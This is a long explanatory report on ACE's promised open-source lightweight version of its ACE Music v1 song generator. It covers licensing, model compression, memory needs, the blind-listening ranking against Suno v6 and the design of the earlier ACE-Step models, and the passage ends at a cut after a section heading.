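# The planned open-source lightweight version of ACE Music v1

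## What ACE has promised, and the terms needed to judge it

In November 2026 the music software company ACE said it would release an open-source, lightweight version of ACE Music v1 before the end of the year. ACE Music v1 turns a typed description or a set of lyrics into a finished recording with singing and instruments. It runs on ACE's servers, so ACE sets the terms and prices. An open version would let people run something like it on their own computers. That same month, *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article by the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that the full model had just beaten Suno v6, the market leader's newest model, in a blind listening ranking of songs with vocals.

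That is only the gist of what ACE said. The exact words, the day and the channel are unconfirmed, so it would be a mistake to rely much on any particular phrase in the promise. The press was more interested in the ranking. DoNews' 18 November column *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* covers the scores and the founders' musical backgrounds but never mentions an open version.

News coverage up to 5 December 2026 reports no release. The model could already be out, because developers often upload open models to GitHub or Hugging Face before the press notices. On a plain reading, ACE also has until 31 December, so the lack of news does not mean it has missed its date.

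The gist fixes a parent model, a deadline and two adjectives. Even the link to the parent is loose. ACE could compress ACE Music v1 itself, or it could train a separate small model on similar data and call that a version of ACE Music v1. A good deal else is unsettled:

- How many parameters will the model have, and what graphics card will it need?
- Will ACE let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model? If so, under what licence?
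- Will the code that trained the model come with it, or any of the training data?
- In which languages will it sing?
- Will it only generate new songs, or also edit existing ones, for instance by replacing one line of a verse?
- Will it keep the stage in which ACE Music v1 writes an editable score before it produces any sound? Without that stage, users would get a generator of recordings and lose the chance to correct a chord before hearing it.
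- Will it carry the name ACE-Step? ACE already has a line of open models under that name, the latest of which Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Step 1.5*, described and published with code and weights. A new member of that line might or might not count as the promised release.

### The company

The Chinese company 时域科技 (Shiyu Keji) uses the name ACE for itself and its products. DoNews, citing the business-records service Tianyancha, dates the company to 2018 and describes its original business as singing synthesis, software that sings a given melody and lyrics. Today it sells ACE Studio, a desktop program in which professionals enter notes and lyrics in a grid and adjust how a synthetic voice sings them. Its ACE Music website, which runs on ACE Music v1, is for the general public. The company began working on models that generate whole songs only in March 2025, according to 量子位, and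 in September 2026 it announced that it had raised nearly $40 million.

网易's *英语四级没过的“学渣”，做AI音乐登顶全球第一* (2026), a profile from the magazine *China Entrepreneur* carried by the portal NetEase, gives a longer history of the company. Guo Jing, who had marketed mobile games, and Zhao Wenxiao, an engineer from Tencent, first built a car-sales chatbot, which they closed at the end of 2018. The songwriter Sheng Cong'er joined them in March 2019. Their first music product was a phone app in which users drew a melody with a finger and an animated character sang the lyrics. The profile dates the launch to April 2020, while 量子位 gives 2019, when the team was still doing the research. In 2022, about 200,000 people a day were using the app. It then went offline amid complaints about sensitive songs in its community, and by 2023 the company had two or three million dollars left.

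Some of the people who had stayed with the app were professional musicians, who used it for demos and for reworking vocals. ACE rebuilt the software for them, and that became ACE Studio. Guo has since said that his greatest regret is not training a song model sooner. (Chinese coverage likes to say that the model took 18 months to reach the top of the ranking. March 2025 to November 2026 is 20.)

*AI音乐公司ACE完成近4000万美元新一轮融资* (2026), a short item in the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) that draws on the investor Shunwei Capital, lists the uses of the new money as research on music models, a larger international team and Miya, a new product for the mass market. The list does not include open releases, though model research could easily include one. 网易 calls the round the largest so far in AI music, which is hard to believe because DoNews puts Suno's funding in the billions of dollars. 量子位 reports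 a more modest claim from ACE, that it is among the best-funded AI music teams with Chinese founders.

ACE can afford to release a free model, within limits. 网易 reports nearly 100,000 paying creators, more than $2 million in monthly revenue and a gross margin of about 90%. 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), an October article that includes an interview with Guo, attributes the margin to ACE's ownership of its core model. Releasing the full song generator for free could reduce that income, and a smaller, weaker version would reduce it less. That may be why ACE promised a lightweight version, but this is an inference, and ACE may simply want a model that hobbyists can run. ACE also has a staff of only about 30, which leaves few people to clean up the code, write the instructions and answer bug reports.

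### Open weights and open source

A neural network consists of code that lays out a calculation and a very large set of numbers that the calculation uses. Most of those numbers are weights, and people in the field use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. During training, the computer repeatedly makes a prediction about a piece of training data, measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. Anyone who has the finished weights, and code that can run them, has the model and can use the same version offline for years. ACE could not raise the price of a copy already on someone's hard drive, switch it off or take it back.

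A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is open source, in the strict sense, if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Companies often call a model open source when they mean only that it has open weights.

A developer may put a model's weights online for everyone but forbid commercial use or require large firms to ask for permission. Such a model has open weights but is not open source. For a musician who wants to sell a song, or a start-up that wants to build a plug-in, these restrictions can matter more than any difference in sound. ACE's record gives some reassurance. ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step V1*, a reference page for users of the generation program ComfyUI, lists the first ACE-Step model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. But ACE is not obliged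 to choose the same licence again. It made that model jointly with another company, StepFun, and had no chart-topping commercial model to protect at the time.

A permissive licence on the weights lets people run and modify the model, but rebuilding it from scratch requires the training code and data. Some people don't consider a model "open source" without them. Adapting a model to a new style needs only the weights, a modest set of examples and some code for further training, which outsiders can write themselves if ACE documents the architecture.

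The training data is the part ACE is least likely to publish. According to 硅星人, the company holds about 3 million records of what ACE Studio users kept, deleted and changed, along with some 500,000 cases in which a user preferred one result to another. ACE collects these with the users' permission and trains its models on them, and Guo describes ACE Studio as a natural factory for high-quality data. Competitors cannot get such records by downloading finished songs. Users who let ACE learn from their sessions have also not necessarily agreed to make them public. So it would be generous of ACE to release weights, code to run them and perhaps code to adapt them, and surprising if it released enough for outsiders to repeat the training from the beginning.

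A licence also grants only the rights that the licensor holds. If a record label objected to the use of its recordings in training, an Apache licence on the weights would not settle the objection, and a business that built on the model would have to consider that legal risk separately.

### Three ways to make a model lighter

"Lightweight" can mean that a model needs less memory than another or that it needs less computation. Memory determines whether the model will run on a given machine, and computation determines how long the user waits for a song. The common methods of making a model lighter do not affect the two equally.

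The most direct method is to use fewer parameters. A developer can design and train a network with fewer or narrower layers, or remove the parts of a large network that contribute least and train the rest a little further. This reduces memory use and computation, but it usually also narrows what the model can do, because a smaller network has less capacity for rare styles, unusual instruments and the pronunciation of many languages. Parameter count is a poor guide to quality, since two models of equal size can differ a great deal if one had better data or longer training.

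Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Both receive the same input, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference between their outputs. The student may be a smaller network, and distillation is a way to make it perform better than ordinary training would. It may also be a network of the same size that works in fewer steps. This matters for audio because many music models are diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, each requiring a full pass through the network. In one common method, the student learns to do in a single step what the teacher does in two. Repeating the procedure reduces 32 steps to 16, then 8, then 4. The final model is about eight times faster than the original but needs just as much memory for its weights. Students of this kind can lose some variety or fine detail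 because they approximate in a few steps what the teacher does more gradually. ACE and StepFun have used distillation before. ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step 1.5* lists a distilled "Turbo" variant alongside the base model.

Quantization leaves the network's layout alone and stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. To get to 8 bits, a simple scheme takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value in it, and divides the range on either side of zero into 127 equal steps. With *w* for the original weight and *s* for the size of a step:

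$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{127}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

The file stores a whole number *q* for each weight and one value of *s* for the block. When the model runs, the software multiplies *q* by *s* to get the approximation *ŵ*, which differs from the original weight by at most half a step. If the largest weight in a block is 0.5, a step is about 0.004 and the worst error is about 0.002. At 4 bits, the same scheme has only 7 steps on each side of zero, so a step is about 0.07 and the worst error is about 0.036, roughly eighteen times as large. This is why 8-bit versions often sound or read much like the original, while 4-bit versions need more sophisticated schemes to stay close to it. Quantization always saves memory, but whether it also saves time depends on whether the graphics card and the software can calculate efficiently with the shorter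 numbers.

ACE could combine all three. It could also publish a small model at 16 bits and leave quantization to volunteers. If the licence lets them share modified weights, volunteers tend to produce 8-bit and 4-bit copies of popular open models quickly. Either way, the lightweight version would be a different model from the one that came first in the blind ranking. Its quality could be close to the original's or well below it, and only a new listening test could establish which.

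### How much memory a model needs

A simple rule turns a parameter count into a hardware requirement. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, and since a byte is 8 bits:

$$\text{memory in GB} \approx \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 2 GB at 8 bits. The relevant limit is VRAM, the memory on the graphics card, which is separate from a computer's ordinary memory and usually smaller.

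The first ACE-Step has 3.5 billion parameters, so by this rule it should come to 7 GB at 16 bits. That is close to the 6.71 GB that ComfyUI Wiki lists for the download. Rounding in the parameter count and different ways of counting a gigabyte could account for the difference.

Running a model takes more memory than storing its weights, because the graphics card must also hold the intermediate results of the calculation, which grow with the length of the song. A music generator also usually contains several networks, each with its own weights. One may process the prompt, another may outline the song, and another may turn the model's compressed output into a waveform. Developers often quote only the size of the largest network.

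A later ACE-Step model shows how far this can raise the requirement. The project's description, *ACE Step 1.5*, gives the audio-generating part of the "XL" version 4 billion parameters, or about 8 GB at 16 bits, but sets the minimum at 12 GB of VRAM and recommends 20 GB or more. The 12 GB figure also assumes offloading, in which the software keeps idle parts in the computer's ordinary memory until they are needed, which is slower. The practical requirement is therefore between one and a half and two and a half times what the rule gives for the main network. If ACE announces only a parameter count for the planned version, buyers can work out which cards are certainly too small, but they will need ACE's stated requirements or other people's tests to learn which are large enough.

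## ACE Music v1, the model the open version is to be based on

According to 量子位, ACE Music v1 first writes an editable score of notes, beats and chords to suit the user's request, then generates the recording from that score. Most song generators instead turn a prompt directly into sound. ACE calls its method Symbolic CoT. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer.

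On the ACE Music website, a user can request a song by describing it in words, humming a tune, playing a few notes on a keyboard, or uploading a picture or video for the model to set to music. Another mode lets the user supply lyrics, a style, a melody and chords. A user who dislikes one chord can change it in the score and have the model perform the new version, instead of generating a whole new song.

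How well this works in practice depends on how closely the recording follows the score and how much else changes when a chord is edited. ACE does not appear to have published measurements of either. The score is much less useful if the singer sounds like a different person after every edit.

### Why a language model can edit the score

A recording is hard to edit through text. Three minutes of CD-quality stereo consist of about 16 million numbers, and none of them is "the C sharp in the second verse". That note is spread over thousands of numbers, mixed with the drums and everything else that sounds at the same moment. A score of the same song might need a few thousand symbols, each with a fixed meaning. In ABC notation, a text format that folk musicians use to exchange tunes, one bar can look like this:

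`"Am" A2 c2 e4 |`

The letters in quotation marks name the chord, the other letters are pitches, and the numbers are lengths. Replacing "Am" with "F" keeps the melody and turns the harmony under it from A minor into a softer F major seventh. Language models have read plenty of music theory and can make this sort of change in much the same way as they edit a line of code. (ABC is only an illustration here, since the format of ACE's own scores is not public.)

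DoNews reports that outside agents built on GPT or Claude can write and revise a score, then call ACE Music to produce the song. 硅星人 reports that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can also work directly on projects in ACE Studio, ACE's professional program.

In the best-known example, ACE's team asked Claude for a medley of Chinese-language hits from the early 2000s, 量子位 reports. Claude researched eight songs online, including 晴天 ("Sunny Day"), 童话 ("Fairy Tale") and 江南 ("River South"). It picked out their choruses, put them in one key and tempo, arranged the transitions and wrote an 88-bar score. It then called ACE Music, which turned the score into a five-minute recording. Each song gets about 11 bars. If the medley has four beats to the bar, its tempo is about 70 beats per minute, which is normal for a ballad.

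This is good evidence that a language model can write a long score that ACE Music accepts. It is weaker evidence about composing, because Claude selected and arranged existing tunes. ACE also chose the task and supplied the result, and the number of attempts is unreported.

The medley suggests one way to make a model lighter. Claude wrote the score and ACE Music made the sound, so the score-writing and performing parts can apparently work separately. ACE could release only the performing part and let users bring their own language model. That would save memory but make the release harder to use for anyone without a good language model. This is an inference from the medley, and ACE has not announced such a plan.

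ACE's version of Symbolic CoT, which 量子位 calls ACE's original solution, may be new, but the general idea is older. *Via Score to Performance* (2025) introduced the song model BACH, with the motto "compose-first, perform-later", more than a year before ACE Music v1 reached the ranking. BACH writes a score bar by bar, lets people edit it and then generates the audio. The open model YuE2 also has a published score-first design. The general approach is therefore already public, though an open release may well reveal secrets in how ACE carries it out.

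### What ACE has not disclosed

As of 5 December 2026, ACE does not appear to have published a technical report on ACE Music v1, its parameter count or a description of its training data. The company does write technical reports for models it gives away, such as the one on ACE-Step 1.5 by Gong and colleagues, who include ACE's founders Guo Jing and Zhao Wenxiao. The planned open version might also come with a report, which could be the first detailed account of how Symbolic CoT works.

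The closest thing to a specification of ACE Music v1 so far is 硅星人's October 2026 description of ACEx, ACE's in-house music model. ACE Music v1 entered the ranking a month later and could be ACEx under a public name, a successor, or a separate model. On a single A100, a graphics card for data centres, ACEx takes about 30 seconds to generate a song of about four minutes, at roughly a fifth of the cost of Suno v5.5. When 量子位 tried ACE Music, the service usually returned two songs in under a minute. That speed would fit ACEx, but it is weak evidence because a hosted service can spread its work over any number of cards.

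If the two are the same, the hosted model would take at least fifteen times as long per song as ACE-Step 1.5, an open model that ACE has already released, assuming songs of similar length. Gong and colleagues report that ACE-Step 1.5 takes under two seconds per song on the same type of card. There would then be a lot of room for a faster version of the hosted model, but it would have to do without much of the computation.

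ACE collects some of the user preferences it trains on through a button in ACE Studio labelled "Give me inspiration", which returns two finished songs, 硅星人 reports. It filters these records by signs that the user was paying attention, such as how long they listened, how many editing steps they took and whether they published the song. A blind listening test measures much the same thing, which of two songs a person prefers. Collecting this data is not improper, and there is no sign that ACE trained on votes from the test itself, but a company with half a million such comparisons has a direct way to make its songs win comparisons. There is no account of the recordings from which the model first learned to make music.

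In a July interview with the business publication LatePost, Guo explained why ACE trained its own model (祝, 2026, *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*). He said that makers of video tools can plug in other companies' models, but that other developers of music models do not offer access and no mature open-source model exists. His own ACE-Step 1.5 had been out for five months, so presumably he meant other people's models or did not think his own mature enough. ACE put a large music model into its product in December 2025, and Guo credits it with multiplying the company's revenue within four or five months. A strong open version of ACE Music v1 would give small competitors the kind of mature open-source model that he said did not exist.

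### How the blind ranking works

The claim that ACE Music v1 is the best model for songs with vocals comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its mid-November vocal ranking put ACE Music v1 first with 1160 points, followed by Suno v6 with 1144 and Suno v6-mini with 1132, according to 网易's *登顶全球第一* (2026), an article by the technology outlet Synced. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presented Suno v6 in September as the flagship for paying subscribers.

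According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company takes prompts from a curated collection, along with some from the public that its staff have reviewed. Each model gets the same prompt and produces one track of about three minutes. It must also write its own lyrics, so the vocal ranking reflects songwriting as well as singing and production.

An evaluator then hears two tracks made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks one. Artificial Analysis counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted towards the score. It excludes votes that members of the public cast on the website, which makes it harder for a developer's fans to raise its model's score.

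Before evaluators hear the tracks, Artificial Analysis adjusts them to roughly equal loudness, because listeners tend to prefer the louder of two recordings. It turns each whole track up or down, without compressing it or changing its tone. It also converts every track to the same file format and removes any information that could identify the model.

Evaluators must listen to at least 10 seconds of each track before voting, which is only about a twentieth of a three-minute song. Someone who stops there may have heard just an introduction and one line of singing, and can't judge the chorus or whether the song stays coherent through the middle. Many evaluators may listen for longer, but Artificial Analysis gives no average listening time. A model with an attractive voice and a strong opening should do well under this rule.

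*Music Arena* (2025) describes a different way to run such a test. Its platform, which is unrelated to Artificial Analysis's voting site of the same name, gives ordinary users free access to music models in return for their preferences. These users request music they actually want, whereas paid or recruited listeners may have no interest in the songs they judge. Artificial Analysis's test is somewhat less realistic but allows more control over who votes.

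### From votes to points

Artificial Analysis converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. It assumes that each music model has a single strength, *s*, and that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on their two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A computer then finds the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes as probable as possible. Two models need not meet often for this to work. If A does better than B against the same opponents, that also counts in A's favour. The last step puts the strengths on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where the score *R* is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of *s*, plus a constant. On that scale the formula becomes:

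$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

ACE Music v1 is rated 16 points above Suno v6, so it should win about 52.3% of comparisons between the two (1/(1 + 10^(−16/400)) ≈ 0.523).

The same calculation gives ACE's expected share against other models on the list:

| Opponent | Score | ACE's lead | Expected share of votes for ACE Music v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 16 | 52.3% |
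| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 28 | 54.0% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1101 | 59 | 58.4% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 160 | 71.5% |

Artificial Analysis fixes MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000 points as the reference for its scale. Even there, listeners should prefer the lower-ranked song more than a quarter of the time.

Describing each model by a single strength is a simplification, because one model could be better at K-pop and another at jazz. The overall score would then depend on how many prompts in each genre were in the collection. Artificial Analysis also ranks models by genre, but the press reports on ACE's win give only the overall score.

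### Whether the lead differs from a tie

Scores of this kind have a margin of error, because a different batch of votes would have given a slightly different result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the vocal ranking as of 3 November, before ACE Music v1 was added, gives Suno v6 a 95% interval of 1126 to 1162 (plus or minus 18 points), based on 3,037 samples. ACE's score of 1160 falls within that interval.

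Judging the lead properly would also require ACE's interval and number of votes, which 量子位, 网易 and DoNews do not give and which do not seem to be public elsewhere. The other models' figures still allow a rough estimate. In early November, all of them except the fixed reference, MiniMax Music 3.0, had a margin of error of 18 points, with 3,000 to 3,400 samples each. Because scores are measured relative to that reference, the 18 points for Suno v6 are the uncertainty in its lead over MiniMax Music 3.0. If all models are compared with each other about equally often, the gap between any two is about equally uncertain.

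If ACE Music v1 received about as many votes as the other models, its lead over Suno v6 would be 16 points, give or take 18. It could be anywhere from 2 points behind to 34 ahead, which corresponds to between 49.7% and 54.9% of the votes between the two. A tie is just within that range. As a newcomer, ACE Music v1 may well have received fewer votes. With 1,000, the margin of error would grow to roughly 26 points, making a tie more plausible. ACE Music v1 is more likely to be the better model, but the published figures do not establish that it is.

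In the November table, Eleven Music v2.5 had 1016 points and MiniMax Music 3.0 had 1000, the same 16-point gap. Artificial Analysis lists a range of plausible ranks for each model, and both ranges included seventh place, so the company did not treat a gap of this size as settling which model ranked higher.

网易 argues that ACE's lead is strong by comparing it with the 12 points between second and third. The comparison gives little support, because Artificial Analysis considered those 12 points too few to separate the two Suno models, either of which could have been first. DoNews is more careful and calls the lead slight and the win partly a matter of chance, although the same column earlier denies that luck played a part.

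Artificial Analysis ranks music without vocals separately, and DoNews reports that Suno v6 led that list with 1148 points. The column describes vocals as ACE's strength, which makes sense for a company that began with singing synthesis, but it gives no instrumental score for ACE Music v1. The 1148 and the 1160 come from different sets of votes, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

ACE was the first rival listed above Suno in the Artificial Analysis ranking of songs with vocals, but another had already been listed above Suno for instrumentals. In the *Instrumental Leaderboard*, a table from September 2026 without Suno v6, Mureka V9 stood at 1177 and Suno V5.5 at 1171. The 6-point gap was well within the margin of error, and Suno V5.5 was no longer Suno's newest model by then. Still, the table weakens the popular claim, made by 网易, that Suno's flagship had held first place in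 the music rankings ever since its inclusion.

### What reviewers heard

The favourable hands-on reviews come from a handful of listeners who knew what they were testing. 量子位 compared three pairs of songs by ACE Music v1 and Suno v6, in math rock (rock with irregular rhythms), K-pop and roots reggae, and invited readers to guess which was which. The writer found ACE's voices more natural, especially a clear female voice in the K-pop song, and thought Suno's floated a little, as though under an electronic film. The writer also said that some of the choices were hard.

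The outlet then looked for weak spots by requesting less common styles: African instrumental music, avant-garde psychedelic space rock and a sacred choral piece. The results were better than the writer had expected. The rock track reminded the writer of early Pink Floyd, and the choral piece built slowly from low voices to something solemn. The test doesn't show whether the African piece was faithful to any particular tradition, which only a listener who knows that tradition could judge. A piece of background music for a restaurant sounded familiar enough to have come from a clothes shop, though that may not be a flaw in background music.

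The writer's main reservation was about Chinese singing. A rap with a lot of words came out clearly and had a catchy hook, but the writer still concluded that ACE's Chinese songs had more room for improvement than its foreign-language ones. The writer attributes this to a shortage of good singing recordings, the difficulty of matching lyrics precisely to sound, and the tones of Chinese, in which pitch helps distinguish words. The pitches of the tones can conflict with those of the melody.

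Another explanation is that a Chinese reviewer notices mistakes more easily in Chinese than in other languages. The same writer found songs in the styles of Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia convincing, but joked that not understanding the words might have helped. A Thai listener could rank the languages in the opposite order. A proper comparison would need native speakers of each language. The Artificial Analysis score cannot replace that comparison because its methodology does not give the evaluators' languages or break the results down by language.

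网易 reports similar impressions from a ballad about friends who drift apart and meet again, a funk song about a perfect day off and a K-pop dance track. It describes the funk arrangement as layered but not crowded, and says the K-pop song moved smoothly between different voices and a rap. Both this review and the one in 量子位 say that the vocals are good and that the model can handle very different styles. Neither review tests the effect of editing a score, although the editable score is the feature that sets ACE Music v1 apart from most of its rivals.

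ACE Music returns two songs for each request, and in the singing tests the reviewer at 量子位 kept the better one, which Artificial Analysis does not allow. Ordinary users do the same, so the tests fairly reflect how the product is used, but they make the model seem more reliable than a single attempt would.

### Why a lighter version needs its own test

The score of 1160 points is for the full model as ACE runs it on its own servers, including any processing the service does on a prompt before the model receives it. The score does not apply to a lighter version.

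The loss in quality need not be large. Suno v6-mini was only 12 points behind Suno v6 in early November, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. If v6-mini is a smaller model, as its name suggests, Suno has shrunk a leading music model with little or no loss that listeners could detect. But Suno runs both models on its own servers, so v6-mini may still be much too large for a home computer. ACE would have to fit its version onto cheaper hardware, which is likely to reduce quality more.

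The open version might not get onto Artificial Analysis's vocal list, which includes only models that can write lyrics and sing them from a prompt alone. A release that left out the lyric writer to save memory would not qualify by itself. Artificial Analysis also typically tests models through online services, so somebody would probably have to host the open version first, and the company would have to consider it important and competitive enough to include.

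A score from blind comparisons would miss some of what makes an open model attractive. Evaluators hear one finished track per prompt, so they cannot reward a model for letting the user correct the musical score, or for making ten versions of a song in the time a slower model makes one. A lightweight model could lose most of its blind comparisons and still be the better tool for a patient musician with a good ear.

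The most useful experiment would be to give the full and lightweight versions the same prompts and have listeners compare the results without knowing which version produced which. A large difference would take few votes to detect. If the lightweight version had lost 60 points, listeners should prefer the full model 58.5% of the time, and about 130 votes would be enough to distinguish that result from an even split at the usual 95% level. A loss of 16 points, the size of ACE's lead over Suno v6, would take about 1,800 votes.

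## ACE-Step and ACE-Step 1.5, the company's earlier open models

ACE has released two generations of open song models that run on home computers, ACE-Step in May 2025 and ACE-Step 1.5 in February 2026. It developed both with StepFun, a Chinese AI company that supplied the computing power. These releases are the best available evidence of what ACE publishes, what it withholds and how much quality it gives up to fit a model onto an ordinary graphics card.

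### The first ACE-Step

*ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that generates four minutes of music in 20 seconds on an A100. A diffusion transformer produces a compressed spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A second network decompresses the spectrogram, and a third converts it into a waveform.

Part of the speed probably comes from the type of transformer. An ordinary transformer compares every moment of a song with every other, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work. ACE-Step uses a linear version, in which the work only doubles. On an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, ACE-Step generated music 15.6 times faster than real time, while DiffRhythm, a smaller open rival with 1 billion parameters, generated it 10 times faster.

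Lyrics were harder to get right. Without extra guidance, the model left words out or sang them at the wrong time. The team added a second training goal to make the output of one of the network's inner layers more like the outputs of two existing networks, one for music and one for multilingual speech. When they removed this goal, the singing matched the lyrics much less closely.

The training set contained 1.8 million pieces of music, about 100,000 hours in 19 languages, mostly English. Training took about 264 hours on 120 A100 GPUs, or roughly 31,700 GPU-hours.

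The ACE-Step paper describes several weaknesses. The model's last network worked in mono at a fairly low resolution, which limited the sound quality. The model did not always follow the requested style or lyrics, and users might need several attempts to get a good song.

In a blind test organised by StepFun, 32 listeners gave ACE-Step about 78 to 85 points out of 100 on four qualities, compared with 70 to 75 for Suno v3. They gave Udio v1 less than 15 on every quality. Scores that low are unusual for a commercial product and may be due to the choice of samples or the way the scores were scaled. User feedback, which the paper also cites, placed ACE-Step between Suno v3 and v3.5, though Suno v4 was already out by then.

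### From a request to a recording in ACE-Step 1.5

ACE-Step 1.5 uses a language model to plan the song and a diffusion transformer to produce the sound. The language model comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, all built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The standard diffusion transformer has about 2 billion parameters.

If a user asks for a sad song about leaving home, the planner first writes out the tempo, key, length and structure as plain text. It expands the request into a fuller description of the sound, and can write the lyrics. It then produces five audio codes for each second of music, each chosen from about 64,000 possibilities. The 1,200 codes for a four-minute song take up about 2.4 kilobytes and give a rough outline of the melody and rhythm. The diffusion transformer uses the codes, the description and the lyrics to generate the recording.

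The plan in ACE-Step 1.5 is less editable than the score that ACE Music v1 writes. A user can change the tempo from 90 to 120 or rewrite a line of the lyrics, because those parts of the plan are text, but can't find the second chord of the chorus among 1,200 code numbers. If ACE left the score stage out of the planned open version, that version would work much like ACE-Step 1.5, though it might sound better.

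The diffusion transformer works on compressed audio. One second of stereo sound at 48,000 samples per second is 96,000 numbers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, reduces them to 25 frames of 64 numbers each, or 1,600 in all, a 60-fold reduction. Gong and colleagues give the compression as 1,920 times because they count samples per frame. The autoencoder handles waveforms directly, so ACE-Step 1.5 does without the spectrograms and mono output of its predecessor.

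The transformer then joins the frames in pairs, which leaves 3,000 positions for a four-minute song. Half of its layers combine information only from neighbouring positions, which takes little computation and works well for details such as drum hits. The other half combine information from the whole song, so that the last chorus can resemble the first.

The same network can also edit songs. To replace part of a song, the software gives the network the existing audio and a mask marking the part to regenerate. To make a cover, the software keeps a rough coded version of the original and changes the style description. The base version can also pull a single instrument out of a mix, add a new layer or build an arrangement around one track.

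### How ACE made the fast version

A diffusion model needs many steps because it cannot guess a whole song from noise at once. Gong and colleagues gave the calculation in 2025 for the first ACE-Step. With *x*₀ for the compressed song, *z* for random noise and *σ* for the share of noise, from 0 to 1:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma z, \qquad v = z - x_0, \qquad x_0 = x_\sigma - \sigma v$$

During training, the network receives the noisy mixture *x*<sub>σ</sub> and predicts *v*, the difference between the noise and the song. If the prediction were perfect, subtracting *σv* from the mixture would give the song in one step. But when the input is pure noise, thousands of songs would fit the prompt, and the network's best guess is close to their average, a blur. So the software removes only a little noise, runs the network again on the clearer result, and repeats this 50 times.

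ACE distilled this into a "turbo" model that takes 8 steps. During training, the student generates a compressed song in a few steps. The procedure adds noise to the song and gives it to both the teacher and a second network that keeps training on the student's output. The difference between their predictions indicates how the student's music differs from the teacher's, and the procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The student has to match the general range of the teacher's music, but it doesn't have to copy the teacher's result for each input, as it does in the step-halving method described earlier.

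Gong and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real music from the student's when both are in compressed form. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this harder, which sharpens the sound. They also randomly varied the spacing of the steps between noise and finished audio during training, so that the student does not come to depend on a single schedule.

The ACE-Step 1.5 paper reports a 200-fold speed-up in one passage and "over 100×" in another. The 50-step models use guidance, which normally runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference, so each song takes 100 runs. The turbo model needs no guidance and takes 8 runs, so distillation by itself should make generation only about 12.5 times faster. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from faster software or a slower point of comparison,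 but the paper gives no breakdown.

The ACE-Step 1.5 paper also states that the student sounds better than its teacher. This is possible because the discriminator gives the student information from real recordings, but the published scores cover only the student, so they cannot confirm it.

A table on the Gong and colleagues project page rates the turbo model "very high" for quality and "medium" for diversity, while the base model gets "medium" and "high". An intermediate version, which had extra training on the best recordings but no distillation, also gets "medium" for diversity. By ACE's labels, then, the loss of variety came from the extra training. Distillation made the model harder to adapt, since ACE rates fine-tuning as "medium" for the turbo version and "easy" for the other two. If ACE also releases an undistilled copy of the planned open version, as it did with ACE-Step 1.5, musicians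 should find that copy easier to train on their own style.

### Rewards from the model itself

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many developers take the scores from people, or from a network trained to predict what people like. To avoid the biases of both, Gong and colleagues based the scores on signals from inside ACE-Step 1.5.

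The planner can also run backwards, from audio codes to a description. The team used this to check whether a set of codes fitted the request. A simple check would measure how probable the description is, given the codes, but that would favour bland phrases like "a pop song with drums", which suit almost anything. They used pointwise mutual information instead. With *c* for the description and *a* for the audio codes:

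$$\mathrm{PMI}(c, a) = \log \frac{p(c \mid a)}{p(c)}$$

In a made-up example, a bland phrase has a probability of 1 in 100 with or without the codes, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The probability of a precise phrase rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 given the codes, so the ratio is 100 and the reward is high. In the actual final reward, style counts for half, lyrics for 30%, and details such as tempo and key for 20%.

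For the diffusion transformer, the reward measured whether the singing followed the lyrics. While a transformer generates audio, it gives each word a weight for each moment of the song. When the singing follows the lyrics, every word's weight has a clear peak, and the peaks come in the same order as the words. The reward falls when words have no peak or the order jumps backwards. Gong and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% with people's judgements of whether words and singing line up, but do not describe how they measured it.

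These rewards are easy to obtain because they need no human listeners. But a model cannot use them to correct mistakes it does not recognize. If the planner mistakes a cello for a viola when it writes the codes, it may make the same mistake when it checks them. The rewards also do not measure which of two well-made songs people enjoy more.

ACE has since collected about 500,000 such choices from the users of ACE Studio. It has not described how it will make the planned open version. If it distils that version from ACE Music v1, the open model could gain some of the benefit of those choices without ACE publishing any user records.

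The reinforcement learning is also only partly available to the public. The project page lists it for all three planners but for none of the diffusion models. In February 2026, an earlier copy of the page marked the largest planner and one more eight-step diffusion model "To be released". ACE published the planner within months. The other model may have been a version with reinforcement learning that never came out, or the larger turbo model released in April.

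### What the hardware claims cover

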